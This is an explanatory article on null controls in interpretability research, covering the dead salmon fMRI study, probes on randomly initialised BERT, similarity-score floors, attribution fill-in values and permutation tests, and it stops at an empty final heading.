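# Null controls in interpretability: checking that a finding about a model's internals is not produced by noise or by the metric

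## What a null control is, and why measurements of model internals need one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A modern language model contains billions of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them, so researchers use indirect measurements, such as the accuracy of small classifiers trained on the network's internal states. A good score usually counts as evidence that the network represents the property being tested, such as whether a film review is favourable.

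Many of these instruments also give good scores when there is nothing to find. The standard check for this is a null control, in which the researcher runs the same measurement on a case that lacks the claimed property. If the score is about as good as the original, the original score is not evidence for the property. The practice is much older than AI research, and its best-known example comes from brain imaging.

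### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead fish in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. These scanners track changes in blood oxygen, a proxy for neural activity, in thousands of small boxes of tissue called voxels. The team showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. Then, voxel by voxel, they tested whether the signal was higher during the photographs than during rest. (Retellings sometimes have the scanner finding regions that respond to emotion. The test only compared photographs with rest.)

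The salmon study counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three voxels. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if only chance were involved. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 met both criteria. The cluster that drew the most interest measured 81 cubic millimetres and was in the salmon's brain cavity.

The cause is the number of tests. At a threshold of 0.001, about one in a thousand tests of pure noise passes by chance, so 8,064 tests should give about eight false hits before the cluster rule removes any. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false hit would be 1 − 0.999^8064, or about 99.97%. But the usual smoothing of the images makes neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so the tests are not independent and false hits come in clumps. The problem is worse in human scans, which involve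 more tests. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* puts a typical experiment at more than 100,000, which would yield up to 100 false voxels at the same threshold.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy in the journal version of the study, published under the same title. The first limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false positive across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to do this. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for the salmon would lower 0.05 to roughly 0.000006. The team used a less strict method that takes the smoothness of the images into account. The second remedy limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported hits that are false. The usual procedure ranks all m p-values from smallest to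 largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest rank whose p-value is at most k × q / m, and q is the share of false hits the researcher will tolerate. For all 16 salmon voxels to pass at q = 0.05, the largest of their p-values would have had to be below about 0.0001. No voxel remained significant under either correction, even when the team relaxed the limits to 0.25.

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Go Figure* that the study's only message was that researchers should correct for multiple tests. People often cite it instead as proof that fMRI is unreliable. Taylor and colleagues partly blame the study's only figure, which shows the clusters before correction but not the empty map afterwards. Neuroimagers have largely followed the study's advice. Bennett and colleagues counted corrected statistics in 74% of the relevant 2008 papers in one leading journal, and Yeung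 (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found them in 95.6% of 388 papers from 2017, across 125 journals.

Corrections can also fail, because every correction formula rests on assumptions about the noise. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested those assumptions on scans of 499 healthy people at rest, running three million analyses as if the people had been performing a task. *Cluster Failure Revisited* (2018) explains that two groups of healthy people should not differ, so a method with a stated false positive rate of 5% should find a difference 5% of the time. According to the abstract of *Cluster failure*, the standard methods were too cautious for single voxels and invalid for clusters. Running the whole analysis on data with no task effect exposed this fault in the correction, and interpretability researchers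 need the same kind of test.

### What researchers measure inside a network

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and passes them through a stack of processing stages called layers. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from and adds to a running vector, called the *residual stream*, at every position.

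Four terms come up throughout the literature. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. A *lens* turns an intermediate activation into a ranking of vocabulary words that a person can read. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features out of many, in the hope that single features will match recognisable concepts. A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. They typically test the claim by intervening, for example by switching off the other components.

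With any of the four, a researcher can try every layer, thousands of features and several settings, then report the combination that worked. The check therefore needs to cover the whole *pipeline*, meaning every step from raw activations to the reported number, including the choice of layer, features and settings.

### A salmon made of random numbers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides the direct parallel to the fish. It took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and replaced the trained weights with random ones, so the network had learned nothing. The paper ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through this network, averaged the activations over each sentence, and extracted each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. It then correlated each component with the review's label, positive or negative. At some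 layers, some components correlated with the label at p below 0.05. A simple probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen in training.

The correlations have the same problem as the dead salmon result, which came from running many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. If 200 pairs of layer and component were tested and no real effect existed, about ten would still pass at 0.05 by chance. The paper omits the correction on purpose, to show what a careless pipeline returns, and says these weak correlations probably would not survive one. It calls this demonstration the easy case. The harder cases are effects that are large relative to chance but no larger than the effects in a randomised network.

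The probe result suggests how those arise. A randomly initialised network still assigns a different vector to every word, and random layers scramble these vectors without erasing the differences between them. A probe can therefore learn that the vector for "dreadful" tends to go with bad reviews. The result isn't due to chance, and more data would only make it more certain. The probe learns the sentiment from the reviews, and the network only passes the words along. The problem is not limited to probes, as the paper also collects published reports of plausible findings in random networks for SAEs, circuit discovery and other causal methods.

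### The controls, on one example

Suppose that a researcher trains a sentiment probe on one layer of a trained language model, using 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and reaches 80% accuracy on held-out reviews. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The *chance baseline* is the score from guessing randomly or always giving the most common answer, here 50%. A *null control* is the same pipeline run on a case that lacks the claimed property but is otherwise as similar as possible. For example, the researcher could use the same architecture with random weights, where the probe might reach 74%. A single random network's score could be unusually high or low by chance, so the researcher repeats the test on a hundred random networks. The distribution of their scores is the *null distribution*. The researcher then computes a p-value from the number of those scores that are at least 80%.

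*Effect size* is how large a difference is, not how sure one can be that it exists. The effect is 30 percentage points when measured against chance, but only 6 against the average random network. Researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation of the null distribution. If that standard deviation were 1.5 points, the trained model would be 4 standard deviations above the null average, which is convincing evidence of a fairly small effect. Taylor and colleagues also found strong statistics alongside a small effect when they scanned a second fish while showing it a flashing checkerboard. The statistics were high in many places, but the estimated change in the signal was tiny.

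An *adversarial control* is a rival that the researcher builds to score as high as possible on the metric without having the claimed property. For the sentiment probe, this could be a classifier that only counts words in the review, without using the network. If it reaches 79%, word counts alone can account for nearly all of the probe's accuracy. The two kinds of control work well together. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a way to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, requires both a task with randomised labels and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the seen and unseen questions.

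A *positive control* is a case where the researcher knows that the property is present, so a working method must detect it. It guards against concluding that something is absent when the instrument could not have found it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, gives an example from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The instrument measured how much of a direction in activation space lies within a small subspace associated with moral content. Held-out moral directions served as the positive control and should have scored high, but at the position just before the assistant's reply they scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions, drawn to match the spread of the real activations, was 0.557. Activations at that position vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so even a random direction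 overlaps substantially with almost any subspace. Reblitz-Richardson stresses that an instrument broken in this way returns a plausible number and no error message. A low score for some other direction, such as one for refusing a request, would have looked like a finding of absence but would not have been evidence of it.

### Why beating chance is a weak result

Comparing the probe's 80% accuracy with the 50% expected by chance credits the model with every cause of the difference, including the words that reviewers happen to use and the probe's own ability to learn. A good null control removes the claimed property and keeps everything else the same, so a difference between the real result and the control has fewer possible causes.

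The right null therefore depends on the claim. For "training led the network to represent sentiment", the natural comparison is an untrained network. Shuffling the sentiment labels among the reviews instead shows what score the probe can reach by overfitting or by a lucky choice of layer. But shuffling also destroys the link between words and sentiment, so even the probe on the random BERT might well beat that score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other nulls, such as re-randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained copy, and recommends that researchers state which they chose, because different nulls answer different questions.

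*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses a well-targeted null control in its study of models deliberately trained to have a quirk. The study used a lens to turn activation differences into words, and a language model judged how many of the top 100 words were relevant to the quirk. Some words will look relevant by accident, or because the judge's standard is loose. To estimate how many, the study applied the judge for one quirk to models trained to have a different quirk. The lens and the judging procedure stayed the same, so only the match between model and quirk was missing. The study then fitted a distribution to the control scores and took the upper end of its 95% interval as the noise floor.

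Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows how far a raw score can mislead even without any search or bad luck. Garg reads each probe score between a floor, which is what a declared set of simple inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, and probed them for the studies' total precision, which a model needs in order to weight the studies. On data like the training data, the probe of the largest model had an R² (the share of variance it explains) of 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82. On a different kind of data, the score fell to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, to 0.47, and the floor rose to 0.09. The score went from 78% to 82% of the way from floor to ceiling, so the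 probe was extracting about as much of the available information as before, from data that was less informative. Compared with a fixed baseline of zero, the drop from 0.64 to 0.40 would have wrongly suggested that the model's representation had broken down.

### Two questions for every result

Researchers who report a finding about a model's internals need to check whether noise could produce the same score, and whether the metric could produce it even if the model lacked the claimed property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes nearly the same distinction. It separates estimation error, which covers random variation and missing statistical corrections, from a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. According to the paper, ordinary statistical practice can deal with estimation error, and null controls can deal with much of the mismatch. The paper treats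 it as a deeper problem that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well.

A finding can be too large to be noise and still fail a control for the metric. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) looked for traces of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a model further on example answers. The authors used an SAE to rewrite activations as features, built graphs from the features, and measured how much the graphs overlapped. The change after fine-tuning was 15.9 standard deviations from the average difference between training runs that varied only in their random seed, which is too far for noise to explain. The authors then repeated the analysis with random directions in place of the SAE's trained ones, keeping the number of features and matching how many were active at a time, and the distance was 16.4 standard deviations.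 Fine-tuning does leave a detectable trace, but the trace is not evidence about the features the SAE had learned, so the authors decline to call it an "SAE signature". They also note that they drew only one set of random directions.

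## How noise or the metric alone can produce a score

A network can score high on a measurement without having the claimed property, for at least five reasons. The probe may be able to fit any labels, or the researcher may have kept only the best of many attempts. The metric may give high values to pure noise, or it may depend on a setting that has little to do with the network. The inputs alone may also reveal the label. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate how large most of these effects can be.

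### A linear probe can fit any labels

A linear probe multiplies each of the d numbers in an activation by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. It therefore has d + 1 numbers to adjust. Suppose that a researcher takes d + 1 activations and labels each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. The probe fits them all if it solves

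w · x_i + b = y_i, for i = 1, …, d + 1,

where x_i is an activation, y_i its label, w the weights and b the bias. These are d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. They have a solution for every possible set of labels as long as the points are in general position, which here means that no single hyperplane contains them all. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can split three points in any way you like unless the three already lie on one line. The activations of BERT's base version have 768 numbers, so a linear probe on one layer can fit any labelling of 769 of them.

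A linear probe on 768 dimensions can still fit almost any labelling when the number of points rises somewhat above 769. By Cover's theorem, the share of labellings of N points in d dimensions that a linear classifier can fit equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. (This needs a slightly stricter form of general position.) At d = 768, the share is exactly one half for 1,538 points and negligibly below 100% for 1,000 points. A probe of this width could therefore reach perfect training accuracy on 1,000 film reviews labelled by coin toss.

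Probes with hidden layers can fit even more. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attaches a readout to a network and trains it to predict random labels from the network's features. With ten possible labels, a readout with a large enough hidden layer recovered many more of the random labels than a linear readout did. So the number of labels recovered depends on the readout as well as on the network. The same applies to anything else researchers fit to activations, including the flexible alignment maps in some intervention studies.

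Testing on held-out data solves the basic form of this problem. If the labels are random, memorising them doesn't help the probe with new items, so its expected accuracy on those items is 50% however many parameters it has. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) shows something similar for whole networks, which still differed substantially on unseen inputs after perfectly memorising the same random labels.

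Held-out data does not help if it repeats items from the training data. If every occurrence of "river" has the same label, a probe that memorised the label in training will also get "river" right in the test sentences. Control tasks, which give random labels to word types, measure how much a probe gains this way. Held-out data also gives no protection if the researcher uses the same held-out set to choose the layer or component and report the score, or if the training and held-out data share some irrelevant regularity.

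### The best of a thousand useless components

Suppose that a researcher scores 1,000 components, such as neurons or SAE features, by how well each one predicts a label on 200 test items, half of them positive. None of the components carries any signal, and their scores are independent. Each component is right on any given item with probability 0.5, so its accuracy has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

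√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.0354.

The researcher reports only the best one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the standard approximation for the expected maximum of M independent, normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

μ + σ × [√(2 ln M) − (ln ln M + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln M))].

For M = 1,000 the first term in the brackets is 3.72 and the second is 0.60. The best component should therefore be about 3.12 standard deviations above the mean, at

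0.5 + 0.0354 × 3.12 ≈ 0.61.

A direct count gives the same answer. The probability that a guessing component gets at least 122 of 200 items right is roughly 0.001, so about one in a thousand such components will. Tested alone, that component would look statistically significant, but under a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests it would need an accuracy of about 0.64 to count as significant.

If the researcher can also flip a component's sign, so that a low activation counts as a prediction of the positive class, the search effectively has 2,000 candidates and the expected best score rises to about 0.62. Searching a million components would raise it to about 0.67. With 800 test items instead of 200, the expected best score among 1,000 components falls to about 0.56.

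Real components are not independent, and overlap between them usually reduces the effective number of attempts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić also prove an upper bound that does not require independence, which is 0.64 in this example. The simplest remedy is to choose the component using one set of items and score it on another, where a useless component's expected accuracy is 0.5 again.

### Similarity scores that start far above zero

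Researchers often want to know whether two networks represent the same inputs in a similar way. A popular measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, it subtracts the average activation and then fills a table with the inner products between the activations of every pair of inputs. If K and L are the two tables, the score is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the tables are the same up to scale.

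Independent noise scores near 0 only when there are many more inputs than features. In a space with far more dimensions than inputs, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. The entries for pairs of different inputs are then small, while each diagonal entry is a vector's squared length, which is large and about the same for every input. Both tables look like the same diagonal matrix, so they match even though the networks have nothing in common.

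Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between two random matrices, which simplifies to P / (P + N + 1) when both have N inputs and P features. With 200 inputs, noise with 768 features scores about 0.79, and noise with 4,096 features scores about 0.95. With 10,000 inputs, noise with 768 features scores only 0.07. The problem remains when the representations are really similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove, for a simple model of two representations with a shared signal, that the measured CKA tends to 1 as the number of features grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, whatever the true value.

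Murphy and colleagues also compared two image networks with brain recordings from people who had viewed the same images. As controls, they repeated the comparison with recordings shuffled so that they no longer matched the images, and with random numbers. Uncorrected CKA gave high scores for the random numbers. For magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity, the real and shuffled recordings scored the same, and for fMRI the real ones scored only slightly higher. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal, gave zero for random numbers, shuffled recordings and real MEG recordings, and a small positive score for real fMRI recordings. Without the shuffled control, the uncorrected MEG scores would have looked like agreement between networks and brains.

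Debiased CKA is now in regular use. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports it throughout for this reason, and *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) adds a shuffled-pair control, which scored at most 0.00054 on 25,000 inputs. But according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the correction compensates for sampling too few inputs but not too few features, so scores on real data can still depend on how many neurons the researcher recorded.

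### Do different models converge?

Similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models' representations are not converging. Larger models are usually wider, which raises the floor of CKA, and deeper, which gives researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match. This matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, because part of the evidence for it was that similarity scores rise with model size. The hypothesis holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even across vision and language.

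Gröger and colleagues recalibrated the scores by permutation. They shuffled which caption belonged to which image, recomputed the similarity many times, and took a high percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0),

where s is the original score. When the reported number is a maximum over layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and take the maximum again each time. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best was not enough in their simulations, because the selection still inflated the result.

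They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 image–text pairs. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of each item's k nearest neighbours that both models agree on, stayed near 0.85. The floor of this overlap measure is k / (n − 1) for n items, about 0.01 here, and does not depend on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

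Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the negative half of that conclusion. They show that the average CKA after random re-pairing is exactly

√(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1),

where D_A and D_B are the effective dimensions of the two layers, a measure of how many directions their activations vary along. Different layers therefore have different floors. Their experiments show that the threshold for a maximum over layers follows the highest of these floors, even though the highest score may come from a different pair of layers. If that floor grows faster than the score as models get larger, calibration can erase or even reverse a trend.

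Shi and colleagues then measured the trend with model size as a rank correlation in four families of language models. Calibrating the maximum changed the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, and only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, and prepared the activations as in the original study, calibration did not change the trend's sign in any family. These results are still not strong evidence for convergence, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, so no trend in those families could have a p-value below 1/6. The results also depended on how the activations were normalised. For BLOOMZ at mid depth, a different normalisation changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00.

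The neighbourhood result held up after calibration, but the question of overall geometry is still open. Even neighbourhood scores need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of test images from 256 to 16,384 while keeping k at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times chance.

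### The value that replaces deleted input

An attribution map scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a network's output. The Deletion metric tests the map by replacing pixels, most important first, with a supposedly neutral value and tracking the network's output for the class being explained. The faster the output falls, the better the map scores. The Insertion metric starts with every pixel set to the replacement value and restores the most important pixels first. Researchers in this area call the replacement value the "baseline", but "fill-in value" is clearer because it avoids confusion with the unrelated chance baseline.

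Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, while changing only the fill-in value. They tried 11 values, including zero, the mean, random noise and shuffled patches of the image. The Deletion ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill-in value, both on ResNet50 and on a vision transformer. A researcher who favored one method could probably find a fill-in value that ranked it first.

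The cause is visible even in a linear model. If the output is w · x + b, replacing pixel i with the value r lowers the output by

w_i × (x_i − r).

Suppose one pixel has weight 2 and value 0.3, and another has weight 1 and value 0.5. With a fill-in value of 0, the drops are 0.6 and 0.5, so the first pixel ranks as more important. With a fill-in value of 0.2, the drops are 0.2 and 0.3, and the order reverses even though the model and the image have not changed.

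Picard and colleagues prove a general version. With zero as the fill-in value, the best methods for a linear model are those that rank pixels by weight times value. If the metric instead adds random noise to the pixels, the expected change depends only on the weights, and the paper concludes that methods which rank pixels by weight become optimal. (The noise in the proof lies between 0 and 1, so on average it raises the output wherever the weight is positive. Strictly, the fastest fall therefore comes from starting with the most negative weights. The pixel values drop out either way, so the point about the fill-in value stands.)

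Insertion rankings were more stable on ResNet50, but this was because the metric mostly measured how quickly a map brought the image back to something the network could recognise. On average, 80% of the Insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, judged by their distance from the nearest training example in the network's features.

None of the fill-in values that Picard and colleagues tested for deleted pixels both removed the pixels' information and kept the image close to the training data. Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't solve this, because if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will replace the deleted snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose optimising an image until the activations in the network's last internal layer are near zero, then using that image as the fill-in value. This achieved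 a better compromise on their two measures, but the fill-in value differs for every network.

### Labels that the inputs give away

A probe can also score well by picking up a simpler property that correlates with the label. In the random BERT, that property was word identity, but it can also be position. Subjects tend to come early in English sentences, so a probe for grammatical subjects can do fairly well from a word's position alone. Transformers have to represent position to use word order, so this information is available to the probe.

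Differences in length can also raise a probe's score. Suppose the false statements in a dataset are longer on average than the true ones, perhaps because many of them contain "not". If the lengths in each group follow a bell curve and the averages are one standard deviation apart, a rule that splits the statements at the midpoint is right 69% of the time. A probe that learned only this rule would easily beat chance and might be mistaken for a truth detector. Lens scores have a related weakness, since very frequent words can rank high for almost any input.

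The checks for noise do not catch leaks. The held-out items contain the same leak as the training items. As with the sentiment probe, shuffling breaks the labels' link to the leak as well as to the property, so a probe that relies on the leak still beats the shuffled-label control. A better check is an adversarial control that uses only the suspected leak, or a dataset balanced so that the leak no longer predicts the label.

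The table sets out how to recognise each mechanism and which control exposes it.

| Mechanism | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The probe can fit any labels | Training accuracy is near 100%, even with random labels | Random labels, and held-out items that do not repeat the training items |
| The researcher reports the best of many attempts | The winning score drops on fresh data and rises with the number of candidates | Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels, or choosing and scoring on separate data |
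| The similarity score has a high floor | Mismatched pairs score nearly as high as matched ones, and the score rises with width | Shuffling the pairing, with the same shuffle for every layer, and recomputing the reported number |
| The fill-in value decides the ranking | Methods change places when only the fill-in value changes | Repeating the comparison with several fill-in values, and checking how far each one takes the input from the training data |
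| The inputs give the label away | The score holds up on new data but drops when the data is balanced for length, position or wording | A rival classifier that sees only the suspected leak, or an untrained network |

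## Testing a finding against a null distribution

Researchers usually use a Monte Carlo test to decide whether the real score stands out from the null distribution. Ronald Fisher described a version in 1935 that used every possible shuffle of the labels, and later statisticians extended it to random samples of shuffles and to simulated data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to interpretability.

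### The procedure

1. Choose one number, T, that measures the finding, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data.
2. Build B null versions of the study, for example by shuffling the labels or randomising the network's weights.
3. Run the whole pipeline on each null version and record T.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed score) / (B + 1).

Suppose that a researcher trains a probe on each of a model's 12 layers to predict whether a sentence describes a past event. The researcher tests the probes on 200 held-out sentences, half of them about the past, and reports the best layer's accuracy, 59.5%. (The figures are invented.) The researcher then shuffles the labels 99 times, retrains all 12 probes each time, and records the best accuracy. Three of the 99 null scores are above 59.5% and none equals it, so

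p = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04.

### Why the formula adds 1

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real score is one more draw from the same distribution as the 99 null scores. It is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so the probability that it lands in the top four is 4/100. The added 1 counts the real score, which is one of the 100 scores being ranked.

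Without the added 1, the example would give 3/99, or about 0.03, and a score above every null score would give a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out the cost. When the null hypothesis is true, the uncorrected fraction is equally likely to be 0, 1/B, 2/B and so on up to 1. A test at threshold α therefore has a false positive rate of

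(⌊αB⌋ + 1) / (B + 1),

where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down. For B = 20 and α = 0.05 this is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended rate. The damage is worse when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, where about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect. No correction for multiple comparisons can remove a zero. A researcher who tested 30,000 SAE features in this way would have the same problem.

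The ranking argument works for any B, so a test with only 20 null runs is valid. However, B limits the resolution of the p-value, which cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1). This minimum is about 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. For B = 10 it is about 0.091, so the test could never reject at the 0.05 level.

A small B also makes the p-value noisy. If the true probability of a null score reaching 59.5% is 0.04, a fresh set of 99 null runs would give a p-value above 0.05 about 36% of the time. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a study of protein structures, uses the rule that B should be at least about α(1 − α)/ε², where ε is the standard error the researcher will accept. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.005, B comes to about 1,900. Doing that many runs is often practical, because a researcher who shuffles labels can reuse the stored activations.

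### When the ranking argument holds

The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that under the null hypothesis, swapping the real result with any null result would not change the probabilities. For example, the data might be 1,000 sentences from 50 film reviews, with every sentence given its review's label. Sentences from one review resemble each other, so the real data behave more like 50 items than 1,000. Shuffling the labels sentence by sentence destroys this grouping and so breaks exchangeability, which usually makes the null scores too tightly bunched and the p-value too small. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping, which here means shuffling the labels among whole reviews.

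The test's validity also depends on which shuffles are allowed. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the test is valid if the shuffles form a mathematical group. This means that the set includes leaving the data unchanged and the reverse of every shuffle, and that any two shuffles in a row amount to another shuffle in the set. Researchers have broken this rule by using "balanced" shuffles, in which each new class contains equal numbers from both original classes. These shuffles cancel any difference between the real classes that arose by chance, so the null scores are too low exactly when the real score is high by luck.

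The null runs must also repeat every choice that the researcher made by looking at the real data, including the choice of layer, feature or prompt template. If the researcher tunes the probe's settings on the real labels and reuses them for the shuffled labels, the real run has an unfair advantage. If a choice is hard to automate, such as picking a layer because its plot looks clean, the researcher should make it in advance or on separate data.

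### Searching over layers

In the example, a guessing probe on a single layer chosen in advance would have only about a 0.004 probability of reaching 59.5%. Searching over 12 layers makes the correct p-value roughly ten times larger. The null runs account for this because each also uses the best result from 12 layers.

Neuroimagers have used this method, known as the maximum statistic, since the 1990s. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is a standard introduction, and *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains why the method works. A set of tests contains at least one false positive if and only if the largest null score passes the threshold, so a threshold that the largest null score exceeds only 5% of the time keeps the chance of any false positive, called the family-wise error rate, at 5%.

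Each null run must use the same shuffle for every layer. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that, in a comparison of two models, this preserves the relationships between layers within each model while breaking the match between the models. The null maxima therefore account for the overlap between neighbouring layers, which a Bonferroni correction ignores. Bonferroni also needs far more null runs. For 1,000 features, it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00005, and a p-value that low requires at least 19,999 null runs, whereas the maximum statistic can reach 0.05 with 19 runs.

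When the threshold comes from the maximum score across layers, a layer with high null scores can set it for all the others, as the CKA experiments in *From Plato to Aristotle* showed. A common remedy is to standardise each layer's score against that layer's own null scores before taking the maximum, in both the real run and the null runs.

Searching many components for the strongest result raises the value expected by chance. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) measured how well the distances between demographic groups in survey data correlated with the distances in the activations of each of 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a transformer. To build the null distribution, it shuffled the survey's group labels 2,000 times and kept the best head's correlation each time. Depending on how the groups were defined, these null maxima averaged between 0.21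 and 0.32, and their 95th percentile was between 0.34 and 0.46, so a best correlation of 0.3 would have been unremarkable. The real maxima exceeded the null in every case, and were 0.49, 0.52 and 0.65 for the three groupings that involved race.

Passing this test is stronger evidence that some head tracks the survey than that the winning head is special. When the selection was repeated on 200 splits of the data, the head that won most often for groups defined by religion and party won on only 87 of them.

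### Burns and colleagues: interpretation as many tests

The maximum statistic guards against even one false positive, which is stricter than necessary when a researcher expects many real effects. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) controls the false discovery rate instead. The paper explains a model's predictions through input features, such as the words in a review or patches of an image, but the same reasoning applies to internal components.

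Their Interpretability Randomization Test replaces a feature with K plausible alternatives, drawn from a model of what could appear there given the rest of the input. It computes a p-value by comparing the original output with the K new ones, using the formula above, then selects features with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the ranking method described earlier for the salmon. This is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain way.

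Drawing thousands of replacements from a large generative model is expensive, so Burns and colleagues also propose a One-Shot Feature Test, which draws only one. It records z, the original output minus the new output. If a feature doesn't matter, z is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with z at or below −c is therefore a rough estimate of how many unimportant features have z at or above c. The test selects every feature with z at or above the smallest c for which

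(1 + number with z ≤ −c) / (number with z ≥ c) ≤ α.

In simulations with a target of 0.2, the false discovery rate stayed below the target in every setting except one, where it was 0.212. The tests found as many as 98% of the important features for a neural network with independent inputs. For a model with sharp thresholds and correlated inputs, the randomization test found none and the one-shot test found at most 2.5%. The randomization test probably failed partly because its p-values were too coarse. With K = 100, no p-value can be below 0.0099, so Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.2 must select at least five of the 100 features or none.

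The one-shot test's guarantee strictly requires independent features, and words and image patches are not independent. For a set of independent inputs, Burns and colleagues prove a looser limit of N × α, where N is the largest number of features tested on any one input. They tested 222 hand-picked patches on 50 images at α = 0.2, so at least one image had five or more patches. The limit was therefore at least 100%, which guarantees nothing, although the selected patches mostly looked sensible.

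The tests also depend on realistic replacements. In a photograph of an airship, the generative model filled in a patch of sky so badly that the classifier's probability for "airship" fell from 0.97 to 0.81, and the one-shot test selected that patch as a result.

### Why the effect size belongs beside the p-value

A permutation p-value depends only on where the real score ranks among the null scores, so very different results can have the same p-value. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) trained probes on five text representations and compared each with 200 shuffles of the labels. The scores differed, but all five had a p-value of 0.00498, the smallest that 200 shuffles allow, so the p-values could not show which representation carried more of the information.

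In the example with 12 layers, suppose the null scores average 55% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The real score is 9.5 points above chance but only 4.5 points above the null average, so more than half of the apparent effect came from searching. The 4.5-point difference is about two standard deviations. It is worth reporting the difference in both points and standard deviations, because a difference of many standard deviations can still be small in points.

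Gröger and colleagues note that applying any increasing function to the scores, such as squaring a set of positive correlations, leaves the p-value unchanged. The effect size does change, so a researcher should say which scale was used to compute it.

### What a rejection shows

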